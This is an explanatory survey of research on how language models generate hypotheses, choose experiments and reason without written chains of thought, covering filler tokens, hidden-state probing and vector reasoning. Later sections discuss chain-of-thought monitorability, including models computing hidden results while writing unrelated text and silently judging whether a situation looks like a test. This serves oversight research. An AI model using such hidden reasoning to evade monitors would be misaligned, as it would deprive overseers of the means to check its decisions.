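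The three best models had almost no room to improve, so Chen and colleagues gave them a problem with 160 admissible graphs. Every proposal was still valid, but recovery fell to 72.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71.2% for GPT-5 and 57.7% for Grok-4. The same thing happened on a task that gives the model the top view of a stack of blocks and asks for three-dimensional arrangements that could produce it. With 125 admissible arrangements, validity stayed at 100% and recovery was 65% to 79%.

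In the benchmark's other task, models propose logical formulas that could explain how a trait in two parents determines the trait in their offspring. At the hardest level, GPT-5 recovered 48.0% of the formulas and GPT-4o recovered 14.1%. No model recovered any of the formulas with four or five logical operators.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well cover more of each set.

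### Why valid proposals repeat

Chen and colleagues explain the gap between validity and recovery by how unevenly a model spreads its proposals. Suppose that a model proposes hypothesis *h* with probability *p*(*h*), and that its *N* proposals are independent. The chance that *h* never appears is (1 − *p*(*h*))ᴺ, so the expected recovery is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recovery}] = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal H}\left(1-(1-p(h))^N\right)$$

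A model might propose "A causes B, and A separately causes C" 96% of the time and each of the other four graphs above 1% of the time. Every proposal would be valid, but five proposals would recover only 24% of the set on average. The model would have to make 69 proposals to have an even chance of producing any given one of the rarer graphs.

A peaked distribution reduces coverage even more in larger sets. If *K* hypotheses have a total probability of α, the expected number of different hypotheses after *N* proposals is at most *K* + *N*(1 − α). For example, if ten of 160 admissible graphs have 95% of the probability, 160 proposals will include at most 18 different graphs on average, or about 11% of the set.

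The formula explains why validity can stay high while recovery is low, but it doesn't describe the experiment exactly, because each new proposal in the benchmark depends on the earlier ones. If proposals were independent, even a model that chose uniformly among 160 graphs would recover only about 63% of them in 160 attempts, because some would repeat by chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered more than that. With six nodes, the best models recovered over 99%, which independent proposals could not achieve on average for any set of more than one graph.

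So the strongest models must have been using the record of their earlier proposals. This is fairly direct evidence that a written list helps with the first operation, though the benchmark supplies the list, so the model doesn't have to compile it in its chain of thought. Repeats became common when the list grew long, perhaps because the model had trouble detecting graphs that were already on it.

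Chen and colleagues varied the sampling settings for three models on the hardest formulas, but more random sampling brought no consistent gains. Tripling the number of proposals raised Claude Opus 4's recovery by 1.8 points and lowered Gemini's by 9.9.

A prompt that asked for hypotheses at one level of complexity at a time worked better for some models. Grok-4's recovery of complex formulas rose from 0% to 17.2%, but DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. This prompt gave the model a search order that it had not chosen. The number of attempts at each level also matched the true number of formulas there, which an investigator with a new problem would not know.

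### What the comparison of models leaves open

Chen and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning reduces the repetition but doesn't eliminate it. They base this on their five "reasoning" models, which usually beat GPT-4o and Llama on the harder problems. But as in the planning comparisons, the models differ in size and training as well as in how much they write.

The token counts are another reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4, which counted as a reasoning model, used only about a fifth more tokens than GPT-4o but recovered almost eight times as many of the six-node graphs. DeepSeek-R1 used twice as many tokens as GPT-5 and recovered fewer graphs. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and vary the reasoning, for example by limiting its length or removing the list of rejected graphs.

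Chen and colleagues also read some of the reasoning. They gave three models a single observation that 40 formulas could explain, and asked them to think step by step and explain each hypothesis. All three mostly started with short formulas and moved on to longer ones, but stopped before they had properly explored those with four or five operators, which made up most of the set. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 formulas and Grok-4 found 22, and both indicated that this was enough. GPT-4o found nine and wrote that it had covered all the possibilities.

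These explanations describe the search order fairly well and show where the search went wrong. But there was no comparison run without explanations, so we can't tell whether writing them helped, or whether GPT-4o stopped because it had written that the list was complete.

### Causal questions with similar wording

A model can also answer a causal question by relying on its similarity to questions it has seen. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests for this with pairs of similar questions that have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon will cause an increase in both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will always be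 wrong.

The benchmark has separate sets for three causal structures. In a confounder, one event causes two others. In a chain, one event causes a second, which causes a third. In a collider, two events separately cause a third. Half the pairs in each set have a different structure that reverses the usual answers, so a model can't score well just by learning which form of question goes with "yes".

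The experiment compared three versions of the same model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, each trained differently on written reasoning. The first trained only on questions and answers. The second also trained on written steps, such as that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams and that adjusting for the monsoon removes the link between them. The third trained on the same steps, but the training gradually stopped rewarding the model for reproducing them, starting with the first tokens. Wang and colleagues call this internalised, or implicit, reasoning. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

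| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| explicit steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| internalised steps | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on steps clearly helped, but writing steps at test time may not be the reason, because the training steps also contained facts that the answers alone did not. The steps for the umbrella training question include the fact that adjusting for the monsoon removes the link between umbrella sales and traffic jams. This strongly suggests that the monsoon causes both, which is the answer to the paired test question. A fairer control would give the answer-only model the same facts in separate documents.

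Wang and colleagues then put a passage of irrelevant text before the reasoning steps. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points with explicit steps and 9.2 points with internalised ones. They take this as evidence that explicit reasoning depends more on surface wording. But internalised training gradually stops rewarding tokens, starting with the earliest, which here belong to the irrelevant passage. The internalised model may have lost less accuracy because it spent less of its training learning to reproduce that passage.

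The term "internalised" also overstates what the experiment shows. According to the training formula, the written steps stayed in the input while the model learned to give the answer, and only the reward for writing them was removed. Wang and colleagues also describe both versions as writing steps before answering in the test. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training on written steps, and doesn't show that the model had moved its causal reasoning into hidden states.

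### Hypotheses from the scientific literature

In real research, nobody can list the whole admissible set, so evaluators have to judge proposals by other means. Far more facts might also be relevant. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to identify which medical papers build on one another and then propose a hypothesis. Each of their "reasoning chains" is a series of abstracts in date order, not a chain of thought. Every paper in the series cites the previous one and, in a valid chain, draws on its findings.

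Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, judged which papers actually depended on which. Its labels matched human experts' labels 63% of the time. Vasu and colleagues made invalid chains by replacing some papers with irrelevant ones, or by switching partway to a coherent series on another topic. They then trained a smaller model, with 3.8 billion parameters, to recognise valid chains and find the papers that didn't belong.

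The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.77 to 0.85 on one version of the validity test and from 0.50 to 0.86 on another. The model was still poor at naming the papers that broke a chain, with an F1 score of 0.30.

Its hypotheses improved less clearly. An automated measure scored how well the model's explanation matched the papers it had read. For valid chains, the score rose from 0.305 before training to 0.327 after, a small difference given that scores for individual chains varied by about 0.13. The trained model scored higher, at 0.364, when some of the papers had been replaced with irrelevant ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sound chain leads to a better-supported hypothesis. Medical experts rated the trained model's hypotheses 4.2 out of 5 for feasibility and 3.2 for originality, but they did not rate the original model's.

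This experiment varied the content of the supplied literature but not the amount or content of the model's own reasoning, so the gains come from the training as a whole. Vasu and colleagues did not test what the model would propose if it wrote no explanation first or if its explanation were replaced with a different one.

### Hypotheses before the conclusion is known

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can propose explanations from incomplete evidence. They reconstructed the evidence from 988 documents, including research papers, accident investigations and reports of computer failures, and left out the conclusions. A model might be given server errors and fragments of logs, and asked to suggest causes worth checking. Another language model then compared the proposals in pairs. Its ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts overall,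 though less closely in biomedicine.

The hypotheses drawn from the experts' own documents ranked fourth, behind those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All 15 models had thinking mode on throughout, so the ranking doesn't show how much thinking contributed.

A second condition did add written reasoning. The models could choose from 12 methods of structured analysis, including brainstorming, building a timeline and testing competing hypotheses against the evidence. The written result of each method was input for the next. If writing out reasoning steps generally helps, most models should have performed better in this condition.

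Nine models improved and six got worse, mostly by small amounts. The weakest model, Kimi K2.5, gained 88 rating points, and its share of wins rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost 60 points, and its share of wins fell from 72% to 57%. Stronger models were neither more nor less likely to benefit.

Zhong and colleagues found a possible reason for some of the losses when they read the models' records. In several cases, a model wrote out many plausible explanations during the analysis but left most of them out of its final list. They call this "candidate compression".

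The model may have considered them and rejected them for good reasons, so this doesn't prove that they had no effect. The researchers also saw this pattern in only a few records that they read, without a count of how often it happened. The second condition changed the number of stages and the instructions as well as the amount and content of the written analysis, so we can't attribute the gains or losses to the text alone.

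### Training a system on its own research

A hypothesis is more useful if it comes with a way to test it. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a research hypothesis as having four parts: a claim, a plan for investigating it, criteria for interpreting the results, and alternative explanations. These parts correspond closely to the operations above. One of the system's proposals concerns intensive-care patients whose blood tests suggest their kidneys are recovering while their urine output stays low. The proposal is to investigate whether repeated mismatches of this kind predict death or a return to intensive care. It also lists other explanations, such as that sicker patients may have both the mismatch and worse outcomes.

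In this system, several agents propose, criticise and revise hypotheses, and the system records each agent's contributions. It then trains the underlying 27-billion-parameter model on the contributions that led to highly rated hypotheses. It can also change the software that coordinates the agents. After two rounds, the average quality score from another language model had risen from 4.86 to 5.39.

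| Quality | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| falsifiability | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| alternative explanations | 4.44 | 5.98 |
| data that could settle the question | 3.73 | 4.99 |
| importance | 6.48 | 6.04 |
| novelty | 4.87 | 4.58 |

The system became better at stating what would count for or against a claim, but its questions became slightly less important and less original. It also revised existing hypotheses more often, while the share of episodes in which it started new ones fell from 21.7% to 5.0%. A system that keeps refining its first ideas could easily lose breadth, but the experiment did not test whether this caused the drop in originality.

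Human reviewers found that 41% of the system's revisions improved a proposal and 12% made it worse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 31% of revisions improved a proposal and 32% made it worse.

A separate measure was the share of hypotheses for which a later publication supplied a relevant design, measurement or gap in the evidence. Such publications were found for 6.3% of the system's hypotheses, compared with 2.5% for GPT models and 2.3% for Claude. The comparison with Claude is unreliable because the search used only the first 6,000 characters of each proposal, and Claude's proposals were typically about 41,000 characters long and could begin with notes on sources and revisions. Among proposals that passed the search stage, the rates were almost equal, at 20.8% for the system and 20.0% for Claude.

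None of these comparisons varied written reasoning alone. Training changed the model's weights, and the workflow could also change. The results include better-written tests and alternatives, but they don't show whether writing them led the system to choose better claims.

### Coverage in open-ended research

*HypoSpace* found that additional proposals often repeat earlier ones. A similar problem appears when models propose research directions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from language models with papers that human researchers later published in the same fields. The models could match the range of work people cited and the tasks they took on. They matched the papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete methods and research plans.

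Coverage levelled off well below the human level, even with groups of proposals up to 17 times larger. Giving the models more information about the field had a much larger effect on how widely their proposals spread than on how closely the proposals followed human research.

A proposal that nobody pursued may still be good, and some published work follows fashion, so the published papers are not an admissible set. Still, the levelling off shows that more attempts alone won't reproduce the variety of a research community. *IdeaTaste* varied the number of proposals and the information supplied, but not the reasoning behind each proposal, so it doesn't show whether longer or different chains of thought would help.

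### Choosing the next experiment

The fourth operation is choosing what to observe next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The Researcher, which is either the model under test or a human, describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then designs the next experiment. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so programming skill has little influence on the comparison.

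The main measure is how much computing time the experiments need:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{time the best human expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{time the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

If the expert needs 40 hours on one graphics processor and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Experiments run one at a time, so each result can inform the next choice, just as the experimenter used the result of disturbing B to decide whether disturbing C was worthwhile.

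The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was compared with the best expert attempt on each problem. There were 24 experts, and at least two tried each problem. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of time, have doubled only about every 15 months, so models have recently improved more in how quickly they find good solutions than in how good those solutions are. The problems give quick, clear feedback, unlike much research.

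In this test, the Researcher's written description must affect which experiment the Coder runs, because the Coder has no other information about what the Researcher chose. But the description states a choice the Researcher has already made, so it doesn't show whether the chain of thought before it determined that choice.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not vary that reasoning. Every reasoning model ran at its highest available setting, except GPT-5.2, which ran at "high". A model could also write any number of tokens within 120 hours, because only the experiments counted towards the computing budget. A high multiplier could therefore come from longer deliberation, better deliberation or better judgement that needs little deliberation. Running Opus 5.5 at several reasoning settings on the same problems would begin to separate these explanations.

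Models do less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *TASTE* scores models against expert preference, whereas *TasteVal* measures how the chosen experiments turned out. A model could reasonably disagree with the experts and be right, but *TASTE* would count that as an error.

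Choosing efficient experiments also doesn't guarantee an original result. The company Prime Intellect gave agents, this time without internet access, a research task in which they could repeatedly try ideas and see the effect on a score. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature. This comparison was also between whole models, so a better choice of experiment could have come from the written reasoning or from what the model had learned in training.

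## Reasoning that leaves no written steps

Researchers can test whether a model needs its written steps by having it answer without writing any reasoning first, which is called a no-CoT condition. Any inference must then happen in the model's hidden states. If the model does as well as it did with written reasoning, it didn't need the written steps. Comparing one model's plans or hypotheses with another's can't show this.

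A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still rely on the steps when it writes them, just as someone who can add 38 and 47 mentally may still write the sum down and rely on what is on the paper. No-CoT tests measure how much a model can do without writing, so they don't show how much reasoning it leaves out when it does write.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens are text that contains no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed before the answer in place of reasoning. Each token adds a position where the network computes hidden states that later positions can use, so filler adds computation without adding written steps.

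*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites tests in which two commercial models of 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. The tests used common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. These results left unclear whether transformers can't use filler at all or whether the benchmarks were the wrong kind of task, so Pfau and colleagues designed a task on which filler ought to help.

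In a simple version of the task, called 3SUM, the model is given a list of two-digit items and must determine whether the digits of any three add up to a multiple of ten in each place. For example, 75, 22 and 13 meet this condition, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Twelve items contain 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. One layer of the network can add up a different pair at each dot, the next layer can check whether a third item completes the triple, and the answer position can check whether there was a match at any dot. No pair's calculation depends on another's, so they can all run in parallel.

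A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters learned to solve 3SUM perfectly with dots. Without them, its accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 items.

The model learned this only when its training data mixed rows of dots with written chains that added up every pair in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues instead used chains in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, models did not learn to use the dots effectively.

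Filler also can't replace every kind of chain. All the dots are in the input from the start, so they add positions but no layers, and even a polynomial number of them leaves a transformer within TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, dots can't replace the written rows of the cup puzzle at every length.

Later models began to benefit from filler without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits this discovery to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who tested recent Gemini and Claude models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 34% on three-hop questions with filler that counted to 300, compared with 18% without it.

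### What happens at the dots

Brauer and colleagues studied open models because they needed access to the hidden states. Each prompt began with five solved examples that contained filler, followed by a question, more filler and the word "Answer:". All the tasks had intermediate values that the researchers could look for.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
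|---|---|---|---|
| one fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54%, 72% | – |
| sum of two facts | the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| letter of a name | the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| system of equations | if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79? | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

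Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all gave similar gains as filler, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help. A position can only use information from earlier positions, so this is what we would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

Neither of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also benefited from filler when the experimenters suppressed its usual reasoning. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 46%. When instructed not to reason in words, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts, and on those attempts 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 45.8%.

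Brauer and colleagues first looked at attention to find out what the filler dots were doing. Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek's answer directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and 13–18% went to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another. Much of the information therefore seemed to pass from the question through the filler to the answer.

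They then read the hidden states with the logit lens. A model's final operation turns the top layer's vector into a score for every possible token, and the logit lens applies that operation to vectors from lower layers. For tungsten (74) plus carbon (6), 74 would typically show up at the first few dots, 6 at later dots, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got such a sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but their sum did not.

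Brauer and colleagues could even recover these values without knowing what to look for. They collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler and asked another language model, the judge, what the first one had been working on. The better of the two judges they tried included the right values in its top two guesses 82–94% of the time. Some of that success came from context, such as fragments of element names. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers on DeepSeek's lists with random ones, the judge still identified both in 39% of cases, down from 82%.

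Values that can be read from the filler positions might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They then copied the information stored at the filler positions from one question's run into the other's and left everything else unchanged. For example, the first question in the table adds 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, so its answer is 128. If the other question in the pair were about someone who died at 86, its answer would be 179. With 100 dots, the answer to the question that the information came from rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer.

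In the equations, where the model has to compute the intermediate value rather than recall it, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The transplant changed about 35% of the answers, but only 6% became the donor's answer. Most of the other changed answers were simply wrong. By the strict standard for a causally effective step, only a small share of these transplants fully succeeded. But random damage would not raise the donor's answer by more than 200 places. The model could also still read the original question, which favoured the original answer.

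For sums of two facts, transplanting the values at only the 12 positions where the first fact was most legible produced 93% of the full effect on the ranking. Transplanting the values at the other 41 positions together had very little effect.

### Dots compared with written steps

The result most relevant to chains of thought comes from comparing filler with written reasoning on the same equations. In the example in the table, a written solution would double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243 and subtract 79 to get 164. Brauer and colleagues mapped where such values appeared in DeepSeek's hidden states, averaging over 500 examples each with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning.

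With no filler, all the values appeared at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers. With dots as filler, the early values still appeared in lower layers than the later ones, but the values were spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

Filler therefore seems more like the model's ordinary single pass, with more positions to work in, than a silent version of the written solution. This agrees with the theory, since a written 102 can pass through every layer again, while one held at a dot can't. So although DeepSeek gains 30 points from dots on these problems, writing may help it in a different way. The comparison covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues present it as a visual summary, not as proof that the two computations use different algorithms.

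### Filler that can't see the question

Filler doesn't help every model, and some of its benefit may have nothing to do with reasoning about the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each model saw ten examples, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. Here are the results for five of them:

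| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic. But the experimenters couldn't insert the filler themselves through its interface, which may have skewed the result. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% on that task without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

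The kind of filler mattered more here than in Brauer and colleagues' experiments. Counting as filler did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, but some other sequences did. Several types, including random numbers and the digits of pi, made the model worse with no examples in the prompt and better with ten. On a third task, counting the variables in code, every type helped, and a list of animal names helped much more than the Fibonacci numbers. If filler only provided room for computation, any harmless sequence of the same length should work about equally well.

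Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so no computation about the question could happen there. Qwen still scored higher with filler on multiplication without examples. The filler may have helped there by changing the positions of the tokens or how attention was distributed. A higher score with filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned at the dots. Brauer and colleagues' transplants provide evidence of such reasoning for the equations and sums of facts, but most reports of gains from filler include no such test.

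Training hasn't reliably strengthened the effect either. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen with reinforcement learning and let it choose among types of filler, it developed strong preferences for some of them. But the benefit of using any filler did not persist when they tested the model afterwards.

### How long a task a model can do without writing

Filler experiments use narrow tasks. Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) tried to measure unwritten reasoning more generally in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

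Their measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human typically takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. For a task that takes a human time *t*, they fit a curve of the form

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where σ is the same function as in the model of planning abilities, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half.

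GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The human times are rough because Ward and colleagues had real data or ran small trials for only some benchmarks, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a check, they also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it across eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can solve questions without writing out any reasoning that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure has doubled every 437 days.

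GPT-5.5 may reach the answer by a shorter route that o3-mini lacks, or it may remember it, since some of the questions test factual recall. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 goes through 1,500 tokens' worth of steps in its hidden states. On the other hand, reasoning models are not usually forced to answer at once, and better prompting might bring out more ability.

Models that can write have much longer horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of difficult tasks, more than 500 times GPT-5.5's three minutes. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are mostly software projects, where newer models work as agents and see the results of their actions as well as their own reasoning.

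METR's horizon also grows faster, doubling about every 3.6 months. If both trends continued for a year, METR's horizon would grow tenfold, while the horizon without writing would roughly double. Ward and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write out.

The best models may often not need a chain of thought for questions that take a person a minute or two, but nothing in these results suggests that they could do without one for work that takes a person hours. Ward and colleagues think the equivalent of three minutes of human thought might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for a complex long-term plan. While writing a long chain of thought, a model could therefore make many short inferences that it never writes down.

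### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Planning is a good place to look for such inferences. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model could write the line word by word and find a rhyme when it gets to the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

Anthropic examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work that includes *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers found the model was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the lines, and that it then wrote towards "rabbit". They had expected it to write word by word without much forethought, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

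A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), tested whether changing the planned word changes the line. After a first line about a soldier marching into the night, Claude's hidden states contained "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude then wrote about "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the hidden states, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending affected what the model wrote before it.

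This plan is only a few words long, far shorter than a Blocksworld plan of a thousand moves, and the model holds it in its hidden states while writing the line. It still shows that a model can choose an endpoint and use it to guide earlier words without first writing it down.

### Reading words the model hasn't written

Gurnee and colleagues found "fight" with a method they call the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is unreliable in lower layers, because the network may represent a word differently there than at the top. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ affects the top layer, on average:

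$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here *h*_{ℓ,t} is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *t*′ is that position or any later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a hidden state by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's final operation gives a ranked list of words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging picks out words that the model is generally disposed to say, not just those that fit one text.

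For "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made the same kind of swap in 50 two-hop questions, each time using a random alternative from the same category. The answer that matched the new intermediate ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

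Exchanging the intermediates took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did, by a median of about 17% of its depth. The network therefore seems to find the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs. This counts against the objection that the component for "ant" might already contain some of the answer 6. The models never combined the facts about Russ, Hay and Showing in this way, but those facts were invented and the models had only just learned them, whereas facts about spiders and their legs are common in the training data.

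A single pass can also handle longer calculations. Opus 4.5 answered 49 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the leading value at successively higher layers, and activation patching confirmed that those were the layers where each value mattered. The model worked through three steps without writing out its reasoning, but each step uses up layers, so the number of steps it can do this way is limited.

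In another test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in higher ones. A model can therefore write ordinary text while computing something unrelated, at least when it is asked to and the computation is small.

The representations that the lens picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states, but they produce most of the effect in these tests. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each intermediate from examples and split it into the part the lens picks out and the rest. Swapping the first part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest redirected it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also kept the first part from changing.

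Other processing doesn't depend on these representations. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude could still converse normally with these representations blocked altogether, but it lost more complex abilities.

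So when a model reasons without writing, it often uses representations of words it could write, which means written and unwritten reasoning are not sharply separate. This may also explain why putting an intermediate result into words helps a model use it. However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swapping number words also often failed, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens represents them badly.

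### Returning a vector instead of a word

Some researchers have trained models to reason in vectors, so that a result can return to the first layer without becoming a written token. Coconut does this by feeding the top layer's hidden state back in as the next input. CODI trains a model to give the right answer while matching its hidden states at certain points to those of a model that writes out its reasoning. Both methods keep the extra depth of a chain of thought without producing text, as a model writing in an invented vocabulary still would.

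In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined whether such models use their vectors as steps. They used Coconut and CODI versions of three small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and gave each six vector steps. Then they replaced one step at a time with zeros and let the model continue.

For several models, this changed the answers to grade-school mathematics questions in about 10–20% of cases or more. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10% of answers. The steps that mattered most were often in the middle, and stronger models were less sensitive overall. The researchers also stopped the reasoning early and asked for an answer. Models needed only the first few steps for most of the common-sense questions they could solve at all, but later steps often let them solve more of the mathematics problems.

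Replacing a vector with zeros has the same drawback as garbling a written step. A changed answer shows that the model needed something at that point, but it doesn't show what the vector represented.

Li, Bai and colleagues also traced how changing one step affected later ones, and compared this with models that wrote out their reasoning. Each step in the written chains mainly affected the next one, while effects in the vector chains often skipped steps, and in Coconut often went from an early step directly to the last. A sequence of six vectors may therefore not be a six-stage solution in which each stage builds on the one before. In the written chains, too, the researchers altered the hidden state at the end of each step rather than the words, so the comparison is not strictly between text and vectors.

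Reasoning in vectors is harder for people to read, but not always harder to monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. Monitors did not necessarily do worse with models that reasoned in vectors than with models that wrote out their reasoning, and the result depended on the task and the kind of monitor. Even a written chain may not mention the hint, as the earlier hint experiments showed.

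### Why models need less text than they used to

The ability to reason without writing seems to come largely from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

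A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. One plausible reason is that people seldom write out every step of an argument, so a model has to supply the missing steps within a single pass to predict the next word. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

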